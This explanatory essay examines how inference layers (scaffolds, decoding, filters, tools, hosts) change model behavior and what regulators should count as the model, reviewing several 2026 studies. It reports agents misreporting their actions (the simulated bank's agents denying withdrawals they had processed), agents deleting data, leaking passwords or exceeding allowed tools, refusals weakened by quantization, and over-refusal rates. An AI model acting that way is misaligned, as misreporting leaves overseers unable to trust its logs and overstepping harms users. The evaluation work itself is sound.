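# What counts as the regulated AI model when scaffolds, decoding and tools change its behavior

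## What lies between a model's weights and what its users see

A large language model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers set during training, and a procedure for computing with them. The weights normally stay fixed once a company puts the model into service. What users see also depends on other software, which selects the text that reaches the model, turns the model's output into words, runs searches and other programs, blocks some answers and determines when the work stops. Changing any of this software can change the product's behavior even if the weights stay the same.

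Governments and AI companies now write rules for testing "AI models" before release, documenting them, and reporting serious incidents. Unless these rules specify whether the surrounding software is part of the model, people have to guess. The EU AI Act has separate duties for models and for the systems that contain them. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*. An *inference layer* is anything that shapes a model's behavior during inference without changing its weights, and a *configuration* is one model together with one specified set of layers.

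Up to four parties supply the parts. The developer trains the model. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, runs the model on servers and sells access to it. The app builder writes a product that uses the model, and a business deploys that product to its customers or staff. One company can play several of these roles.

### One request, from the app to the weights

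A bank customer signs a loan agreement on October 13 and asks the bank's assistant on October 26 whether it is too late to back out. The right to withdraw lasts 14 days, counted from the day after signing, so the customer still has a day left. This example follows a case in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which tests language models in a simulated retail bank on rules paraphrased from EU law.

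A *scaffold* is the code that runs a model in several steps and manages its context, tools and checks. In an app, it places the user's question in a longer text before the model receives it. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the app builder or the bank. In Huyut's simulated bank, the system prompt gave the date and, in most versions, a 1,746-word operations manual. Retrieval can add passages from a document store. One version of the bank left the manual out of the prompt and provided a search tool that returned the two best-matching sections.

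A model can also receive unintended instructions from a forgotten file, which can act as a second system prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends that app builders audit the files their model can access, because GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in them.

The next component is the input filter, often a smaller AI model trained to recognize forbidden topics. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters on its Claude Fable models check everything the model reads, including web results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Many blocked requests then go to a less capable Claude Opus model. Filters can also check the model's answer.

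Input that passes the filter reaches the model's weights, which sometimes have a fine-tuning adapter attached. An adapter is a small set of extra trained numbers that adjusts the output of the original weights. It is a borderline case under the definition above because it requires more training but leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Decoding and temperature

The weights do not produce text directly. They produce a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and *decoding* is the procedure that picks one. Most decoding starts from the softmax formula, which turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

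$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a number that someone sets from outside. Suppose the bank's reply so far is "You" and only three tokens can come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ the sum in the denominator is $e^2+e^1+e^0 \approx 11.11$. At $T=0.5$ every score doubles before the exponential, so the sum is $e^4+e^2+e^0 \approx 62.99$.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
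|---|---|---|---|
| can | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| cannot | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| should | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Of a thousand customers with the same question, about 245 would get "cannot" at the higher temperature and about 117 at the lower one. Temperature does not change how the tokens rank. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches one, which helps only if that token is right. If the weights had scored "cannot" highest, a low temperature would have made the mistake more common.

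Anyone who runs openly published weights can set the temperature, and Huyut set it to zero. Developers of the newest hosted models have largely withdrawn this control. OpenAI tells app builders to remove temperature and the related setting top_p whenever reasoning is switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise refers to a restriction on sampling parameters. App builders instead choose an effort level, from low to max, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers.

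### Tools, loops and repeated attempts

The model's first output for the bank customer may well be a request to look up the loan. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In Huyut's case, this can continue for up to twenty steps. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says the scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how to recover from failures and when to stop.

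Much of the recent literature calls a scaffold a "harness", though the term often covers more. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) goes further and includes temperature, token limits and even the choice of the underlying model. This broader definition suits an engineer who controls all of these, but it is less suitable for a regulator because the company that sets the temperature may not be the one that writes the scaffold's loop.

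Then there is the inference budget: how many steps, tokens and attempts the configuration may spend. Its effect can be very large where a program can recognize a correct answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

a formula that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives as the standard measure for repeated sampling. With $p=0.05$ and $k=50$, all fifty attempts fail with probability $0.95^{50}\approx 0.077$, so the configuration succeeds about 92% of the time. The attempts do have to differ. At temperature zero with a fixed random seed, fifty attempts are more or less one attempt fifty times over.

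Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how repeated attempts affect the share of real software faults a model fixes, using the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The chance of success varies from fault to fault, and repetition helps little where that chance is close to zero. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. More attempts could still make up for a weaker model. At the prices of the time, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with the stronger GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

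Without a checker, most of this gain disappears. Fifty attempts at $p=0.05$ contain two or three correct answers on average and about 47 wrong ones, so the system needs a way to choose among them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) names majority voting as a usual substitute for a checker. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples and for 98.44% with 10,000. With the same increase in samples, the accuracy of final answers picked by majority vote or by a scoring model rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

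### Who adds each part

| Part | Usually added by | Others who may add or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Nobody, as long as they stay fixed |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Developer or app builder | A host that sells fine-tuning |
| Decoding settings | Developer on the newest hosted models; otherwise host or app builder | An intermediary that passes requests on |
| System prompt | App builder | Deploying business; the developer in its own apps |
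| Retrieval | App builder | Deploying business, which supplies the documents |
| Input and output filters | Developer, for models it hosts | Outside host, app builder |
| Scaffold | App builder | The developer in its own products |
| Tools | App builder | Deploying business, which connects its own accounts and databases |
| Inference budget | App builder | Host, through limits and defaults; sometimes the user |

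These are industry habits, and control of a single layer, such as a filter, can pass from one company to another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced that the company had retrained the biology filter, a separate and smaller AI system, and that in testing this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People with questions about lab results got a noticeably different product. The new filter came first to Anthropic's own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's hosting services to follow, so for a time the answer to a biology question could depend on where the customer had bought access. After a block, Anthropic's apps switch to an Opus model automatically by default, but app builders who use the programming interface must configure the switch themselves.

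Filters can account for much of the difference between two separately named products. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the same capabilities. They differ mainly in their safety filters and in who may use them, since Fable is open to all customers and Mythos only to approved ones.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some layers extend what a model can do, while others change which of the things it can already do it is likely to do. Researchers call what a model can do its capabilities and what it is likely to do its propensities, or tendencies; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the terms this way. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats the two as separate sources of risk.

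The difference has a mathematical side. More capability never hurts. In the standard formula from psychological testing, the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\theta$ the level of capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. With tendencies, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves,

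$$\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\cdot\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)),$$

and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Success is then likely only while the tendency $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their illustration is a system with a bias toward red that has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to spoil the choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can be a good deal more biased and still get it right.

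System prompts easily change a model's tendencies. The same team gave twelve models seven graded prompts, ranging from one extreme to the other on traits such as risk aversion, and measured the level of the trait each model then showed. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9. Exceptions included GPT-4o, which reached only 0.60 on introversion.

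Tools and repeated attempts mostly affect the capability side, and a layer that helps on one side may have no effect on the other. When Huyut had a second copy of the model review each action, the share of conversations with a rule violation fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. On loan-withdrawal cases like the customer's above, the share handled correctly stayed at 66.7%, plausibly because the reviewer made the same mistake in counting days. A date calculator would presumably have helped more.

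These two categories are rough. A system prompt that spells out a good procedure can raise success on hard tasks, and an adapter can change a model in almost any way. Filters don't fit well in either category, because they keep users from reaching some of the model's abilities without removing them.

People also disagree about the meaning of "what a model can do". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from showing it. In the earlier example of a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts, one reading is that the ability was already in the weights and the loop only brought it out. Another is that the ability belongs to the configuration, because nobody could rely on it until somebody added a loop and a checker. The arithmetic is the same on both readings. The choice between them depends on what one is trying to assess, which for a regulator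 is the object the rule covers.

### Why a rule needs a defined object

Suppose a law requires the developer of a model to test it before release and again after every significant change. The bank rewrites its system prompt, the app builder raises the number of attempts from one to fifty, and the developer retrains a filter. If "model" means the weights, none of these changes requires a new test, and the bank and the app builder have no duties under the law. All three might require one if "model" means the configuration, but the developer may never hear of the first two. Testing every combination in advance is hardly practical, because even four layers with three settings each make 81 configurations.

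So the definition determines who has duties, what the testers test and when they must test again. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make much the same point in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They expect a vague boundary to put duties on the wrong party, make two parties do the same compliance work and leave gaps in enforcement. In the bank's case, a gap could open if the developer tests single attempts and the app builder assumes that the developer's test covers fifty attempts.

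Three questions bring out how a law, a company policy or a published model document handles all this:

1. What object does it name: the weights, a model, a system, a finished product?
2. Which inference layers does it count as part of that object?
3. Who must act when a third party, meaning anyone other than the developer, adds or changes a layer?

The third question should be asked separately because the change may come from a company that neither the developer nor the app builder has in mind. OpenRouter, for example, is an intermediary that passes app builders' requests to models from many developers. Until June 22, 2026, it ignored one of the reasoning-effort settings for newer Claude models, but it now passes that setting on. An app builder who was already sending the setting could therefore get a different amount of reasoning after that date, even though the weights, prompt and code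 had not changed.

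## Experiments that fix the model and change the scaffold

A rule that covered only the weights would miss very little if scaffolds hardly changed how a model behaves. Researchers can check this by running the same weights on the same tasks, changing only the code around them, and measuring how the behavior changes. Two studies from 2026 did this. Both were pre-registered, meaning that the hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before the data were collected, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. One used exam-style safety questions, and the other had models act as a bank's customer-service agent.

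### Six models on four safety tests

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models in their February 2026 versions: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered the same items in four ways:

- Direct: a single call to the model, with no scaffold.
- ReAct: a loop in which the model reasons, may use a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the prompt.
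- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a last call merges the answers.

The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias, TruthfulQA (817) for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy test (500) for giving in to the user's opinion. A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (500) tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Testing six models in four set-ups on all 2,617 items produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded answers were Gemini's on the sycophancy test, because a different Gemini version had produced them, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

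Averaged over all models and tests, the share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within two percentage points of direct calls, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

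The near-zero effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or run code for hours. This scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 records with the relevant data contain a tool call. In the other three quarters or so, "ReAct" was one call with a somewhat different prompt.

Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The first figure seems to suggest that scaffolds are almost irrelevant, so it helps to see where it comes from. The share explained is

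$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between the group averages}}{\text{variance of all single outcomes}}$$

Each answer counts as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. About 73.7% of all answers were safe, so the variance of single answers is $0.737\times 0.263\approx 0.194$. The four averages above have a variance of about 0.00086, which is 0.44% of that and close to the 0.5% from Gringras's fuller calculation. A drop of seven points would worry most people who run a product, but it looks negligible here because the variance of single answers includes all the differences between easy and hard questions. The 15.1% for benchmarks largely reflects one hard test. With direct calls, models passed 90.8% of the BBQ items but only 33.8% of the sycophancy items.

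### How a near-zero average can hide large effects

Averaging over models hides even more. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce appears to have no effect on average, but individual models do show effects.

| Model | Direct: resisted the user's opinion | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
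| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The pooled effect is the average of the five changes:

$$\frac{18.8+3.3+1.2-4.2-16.8}{5}=\frac{2.3}{5}\approx 0.5$$

The published figure is 0.4 because GPT-5.2 has slightly fewer usable answers and so gets slightly less weight. The gains add up to 23.3 points and the losses to 21.0, so they nearly cancel. The average absolute change is 44.3/5, or about 8.9 points, roughly twenty times the pooled effect. A company that relied on the pooled figure when deploying Opus 4.6 in this scaffold would misjudge the scaffold's effect by about 17 points.

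Chance does not plausibly explain why the scaffolds affected the models differently. Across all four benchmarks, Gringras tested whether the scaffolds had the same effect on every model and rejected that hypothesis with a p-value below $10^{-94}$. The reason the models moved in opposite directions is less clear. One clue is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did so on 50.4% of items and Llama's on 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 18.7% of the items where this happened, compared with 46.0% of the others. These figures come from an exploratory search for patterns in the text, and the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

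Effects also cancel across tests. The multi-agent scaffold's average effect of −0.8 points includes both a gain of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and a large loss on part of BBQ. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, and for the rest the right response is that one can't tell. With a critic reviewing its work, the average model did slightly better on the unanswerable items (96.8% to 98.6%) and much worse on the answerable ones (84.9% to 67.9%).

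A scaffold can improve one behavior that a test measures and worsen another. Map-reduce raised the average score on the refusal test by 8.4 points, partly because models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of them instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Part of the 7.3-point drop has to do with the benchmarks. Three of the four are multiple-choice, and map-reduce turned many of their questions into different tasks while processing them.

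Suppose a BBQ passage mentions Robert and Margaret but doesn't reveal which of them did something, and the options are "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". The first call gets the whole item and writes sub-questions, such as one about the facts in the passage and one about who did it. Each worker gets only its own sub-question, and without the "Not answerable" option it may well name a person. The final call gets the original question with all its options, but also the workers' answers, and a confident wrong answer can carry over into the final one.

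Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs to trace the answer options. Markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call, since not every item had options. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third, but keywords from the system prompt reached every worker. So the workers seem to have received the test's general instructions, but the answer options specific to each question were mostly lost.

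Removing the answer options changes scores even when no scaffold splits the question. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched items with and without options. Without them, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the share of correct answers fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these differences reflect both the new format and the new scoring method.

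In the most direct check, Gringras tested a modified version of map-reduce on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This version put the answer options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
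| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered 29 of the 32 answers it had lost, GPT-5.2 recovered 12 of 30, and Llama recovered none. For most of these models, a good part of the loss came from workers answering a different question from the one the test scores. That part reflects how the test measures safety as much as safety itself, because customers don't usually give a bank's assistant a list of lettered options. The rest of the loss is still unexplained. The restored version also changed the workers' instructions, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of format and reasoning.

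The effect of a map-reduce scaffold also depends on how it is implemented. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lowered the score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lowered it by 4, and its workers saw the original question. Both figures are rough with so few items, but a regulator would learn little from a developer's report that it had tested "a map-reduce scaffold" unless the report described the implementation.

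The wording inside a scaffold can matter as much as its structure. In another of Gringras's experiments, all six models ran through the same chain of four calls, and only the strictness of the review instructions changed. With minimal instructions, every model's BBQ score stayed within four points of its direct score. With aggressive instructions to check for bias, every model's score fell, by 2.3 points for Opus and by 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss was on answerable items, where models more often replied that they couldn't tell. Aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by 18.7 points for Llama. These results are descriptive, without the planned significance tests. Still, a rule that required new tests only when a scaffold's architecture changed would not cover an edit to a single paragraph of the prompt.

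The study tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not hacking, weapons knowledge or deception, and it used only plain default scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the experiment's software, though map-reduce still lowers measured safety by 5.6 points when Opus is excluded from the data. The findings also depend on how responses are scored. If Gringras had detected refusals by keyword instead of with a judge model, four of the five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. Despite these limits, the study shows that a score from direct calls may not hold in a scaffold, and that the average across models is a poor guide to any one of them.

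### Four models in one simulated bank

In Huyut's simulated bank, from which the loan-withdrawal example comes, the models act as well as answer. They can refund fees, transfer money and process withdrawals, and the simulation never stops a forbidden action. Four open-weight models of moderate size each worked in five scaffolds:

- A pipeline, in which the bank's software runs the lookups beforehand and the model returns one list of actions together with a message.
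- A plain tool loop with the bank's full manual in the prompt.
- The same loop with the manual available only through search.
- The same loop with eighty harmless entries of customer history added.
- The same loop with a reviewer, a second copy of the model that can block actions and messages.

The experiment used 39 basic situations, each in two wordings and with or without pressure from an impatient customer, for a total of 156 cases. Running every case with each combination of four models and five scaffolds produced 3,120 conversations. A program scored each conversation from the actions the model had carried out and the messages it had sent. A case counted as correct if the model did everything required and nothing forbidden.

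| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Spread in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 93.6% (reviewer) | 82.1% (search) | 11.5 | below 0.001 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 92.9% (reviewer) | 84.6% (plain loop) | 8.3 | 0.003 |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% (pipeline) | 89.7% (search) | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 89.7% (reviewer) | 87.8% (search, long history) | 1.9 | 0.92 |
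| All four | 92.1% (reviewer) | 87.3% (search) | 4.8 | |

Each p-value comes from a test of whether the scaffold made any difference for that model. The spreads alone are weak evidence, because chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of five results even if the scaffold had no effect. The scaffold clearly mattered for the first two models, but there is no sign that it did for the last one.

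The ranking also changed with the scaffold, with Qwen first of the four models when it had a reviewer and last when it had to search for the manual. Under any one scaffold, the best and worst models were at most 7.7 points apart, while two of the models each varied by more than that across scaffolds. A bank that picked the best model in one scaffold and deployed it in another might have ended up with the worst of the four. However, the margins of error overlap for models next to each other in the ranking, and Huyut treats the exact order with caution.

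The table suggests that the scaffold's effect differs from model to model, and Huyut's test of this gave $p=0.07$. If every scaffold affected all four models equally, results at least this uneven would turn up in about 7% of such experiments, so by the usual 5% standard the difference is suggestive but not established. The experiment may have been too small or too easy to settle the question. In a first pilot, models got between 97.3% and 100% of cases right in every scaffold. Huyut then made the tasks harder before the main run, with a longer manual, calendar dates in place of day counts and a second message from the customer. Even so, accuracy on seven of the eleven groups of rules stayed close to perfect in every scaffold except the search version, leaving little room for scaffolds to differ. The very strong evidence for model-specific effects therefore comes from Gringras's question-and-answer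 tests, and the evidence for models that take actions is weaker.

The reviewer was the most effective single change, reducing the violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4%. Among 624 pairs of conversations, 24 had a violation only without the reviewer and 4 only with it. Huyut had predicted that a reviewer would also block actions that the rules required, but these failures hardly changed (1.6% without it and 1.4% with it). With the reviewer, the model had to process about 1.8 times as much input text. The benefit depended heavily on the rule. The share of correct cases rose from 68.8% to 87.5% for unauthorized payments but did not change for loan withdrawals.

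Retrieval also affected the violation rate, which was 17.1% when the search failed to return a relevant section of the manual and 10.3% when it succeeded. The deploying bank supplies and maintains the documents, so it could make the product better or worse without changing the model or the scaffold's code.

In 26.1% of the 287 conversations with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal, the customer asked for an exception, and it replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. Anyone who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. The rate was highest in the pipeline, at 41.3%, and the scaffold's format probably contributed. The model had to list its actions before writing its message, and in several cases it corrected its date calculation partway through the message,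 after it had already listed the wrong action.

The exact rate of denials is uncertain. It counts only cases in which two language-model judges both found a denial, and one judge alone found denials in 41.3% of violations. One person checked a sample of 100 conversations. The customer's second message was scripted as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denial. Despite these uncertainties, safety testers still need to read the log of an agent's actions, and the scaffold determines whether that log exists.

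Huyut concludes that banks should validate each pairing of model and scaffold, which current US guidance on model risk does not require. The results support this for the kind of model tested. They don't show how large the effect is for the strongest models, or for models that reason before answering, since Huyut switched reasoning off. Such models may count days correctly, which would remove the largest group of failures. The manual is stricter than the law in places, so a violation in the study is not always a breach of the law.

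### Agents that edit files and use office tools

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, seems to show that changing the scaffold has little effect on how often agents cause harm. A run counts as harmful if, for example, the agent deletes data it should have kept or leaks a password. The researchers ran 13 models on the same 100 tasks in three scaffolds: their own simple loop and two publicly available ones, LangGraph and Pi. The average rate of harmful violations was 70.5% in the simple loop, 67.8% in LangGraph and 68.0% in Pi. The models also ranked similarly across scaffolds, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.89.

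This null result arises partly because, once again, changes in opposite directions cancel out. When the scaffold changed from the team's own loop to Pi, GPT-5.4's violation rate fell from 60.7% to 39.2%, while Ling-flash-2.0's rose from 73.8% to 82.1%. With 100 tasks, part of this is noise. If we treat the runs as independent, GPT-5.4's drop is nearly three times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance, but Ling's rise is only slightly larger than its standard error.

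Hu and colleagues exclude from the denominator runs in which the model made no progress or refused without good reason, so that a model can't look safe by doing nothing. This is sensible for comparing models but less suited to comparing scaffolds, because the scaffold changed how often models made no progress, from 11.3% of runs in the simple loop to 22.1% in LangGraph and 20.9% in Pi. We can use the published percentages to count all 100 runs instead.

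| Model and scaffold | Harmful runs | Safe runs | Got nowhere | Published violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, own loop | 54 | 35 | 11 | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, Pi | 29 | 45 | 26 | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, own loop | 76 | 20 | 4 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Pi | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80.0% |
| Ling-flash-2.0, own loop | 59 | 21 | 20 | 73.8% |
| Ling-flash-2.0, Pi | 46 | 10 | 44 | 82.1% |
| Average of 13 models, own loop | 62.5 | 26.2 | 11.3 | 70.5% |
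| Average of 13 models, Pi | 53.1 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-R1's violation rate barely changed, yet in Pi it did harm about half as often and made no progress in half of its runs. Ling's rate rose even though it had fewer harmful runs. On average, switching to Pi turned about nine harmful runs in a hundred into failed ones and didn't change the number of safe runs. Whether that counts as "no effect" depends on whether one cares about the model's judgment when it acts or about how much damage the product does.

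The spread of violation rates can explain why the ranking of models was stable in SABER but not in Huyut's simulated bank. Rates in SABER's simple loop ranged from 51% to 79%, so a shift of a few points rarely lets one model overtake another. Huyut's four models were within eight points of each other. A test in a single scaffold may therefore be enough to distinguish models with very different violation rates. It is much less suitable for showing that a product stays under a fixed limit, which a certificate for a particular configuration would require.

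Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, found large differences between scaffolds, whereas SABER's averages show almost none. They gave agents 210 tasks in areas such as finance, health care and office work, and checked whether each agent kept to the tools, files and information it was allowed to use. They ran three models both in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and in the coding agent made by each model's developer. Adherence to the limits, scored from 0 to 1, was higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenClaw for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.43 versus 0.34) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.53 versus 0.38). For GPT-5.4, it was lower in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenClaw (0.34 versus 0.53).

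The three changes in adherence are +0.09, +0.15 and −0.19. Their average is less than 0.02, which on its own would look like another null result. All three models completed more of their tasks in their developer's scaffold, but adherence improved for two and worsened for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues explain the exception by the number of actions GPT-5.4 took, which was substantially higher in Codex, because violations accumulate as an agent does more.

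This evidence is weaker than that from the two pre-registered studies. The scaffolds differ in prompts, tools and control of the work at once, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The main results have no margins of error. GPT-5.4 also served as the judge for some scores, though fixed rules determined the adherence figures above. The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best overall safety score, but its table lists 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The direction of the changes is probably more reliable than their size.

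### Scaffolds and what a model can do

The evidence above concerns safety. How much a scaffold adds to a model's abilities is a separate question, and the evidence on it is also mixed. Huyut cites Bandel and colleagues' *General Agent Evaluation* (2026) as finding that the same model's capability can differ by up to twelve points between scaffolds.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no such advantage for well-known commercial scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. It mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, a simple ReAct loop and the more elaborate Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. Critics suspected that these scaffolds led METR to underestimate the models. METR's *Measuring time horizon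 using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the results of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with those from METR's own scaffolds.

To allow for chance in the choice of tasks, the scaffolds were compared on many random samples drawn from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

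A clear limit of METR's test is that its tasks run without any human input, whereas people who use Claude Code and Codex often check in and redirect the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The token limit seems not to have been the problem, since raising it from 8 million to 32 million for Opus in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in real-world capability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's own set-up is almost certainly worse. METR's figures count against that view for autonomous work with these two models, but they don't settle the question for programmers who work alongside the agent.

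METR's own two scaffolds also gave different results in preliminary measurements, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each commercial product with the scaffold that seemed to suit its model better, and a comparison with the other scaffold might have favored the commercial products.

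## The same open weights served by different hosts

Two uses of the same weights can differ in other layers besides the app builder's scaffold. Developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publish weights for anyone to download. Outside hosts usually sell access to them under the developer's name for the model. Few customers can do without these hosts. One version of Kimi K2 needs at least 16 specialized processors, according to Moonshot's guide, which Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) cite in *Ventor-QTest*. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found at least one DeepSeek model at 24 of the 29 hosts on their platform in late 2025.

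### What a host can change

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Quantizing a model's weights rounds each one slightly and makes the model cheaper to run. A host can also quantize the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, without changing the weights.

Small rounding differences can change which token the model picks, even without quantization. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one input to a Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the top token, and got 80 different outputs. Some variation is therefore normal even at a single host.

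Quantization can also affect refusals, and average changes can understate the effect, as they did for scaffolds. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a 4-bit cache reduced DeepSeek-7B's refusals of 320 harmful requests only from 166 (51.9%) to 159 (49.7%). But the model answered 22 requests it had refused before, so it must have started refusing about 15 others. The direction of the effect also varies by model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), 4-bit weights lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmless requests styled like jailbreaks by 8.6 percentage points but raised Llama-3.2-3B's by 5.7. These models are small, and larger ones may be less affected.

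The chat template is a more mundane source of trouble. An app sends a list of messages, and the template turns them into one string, with markers that show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, open-source software for serving models. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218. There were three causes:

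- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the computer code for that list into the prompt.
- The parser, which reads tool calls out of the model's text, discarded calls whose labels deviated slightly from the official format.

Fixes to the template and its settings raised the number of valid calls to 1,007, according to the post's final table (its text gives 971). The fixes involved no retraining, but they included an edit to a configuration file that Moonshot distributes with the weights.

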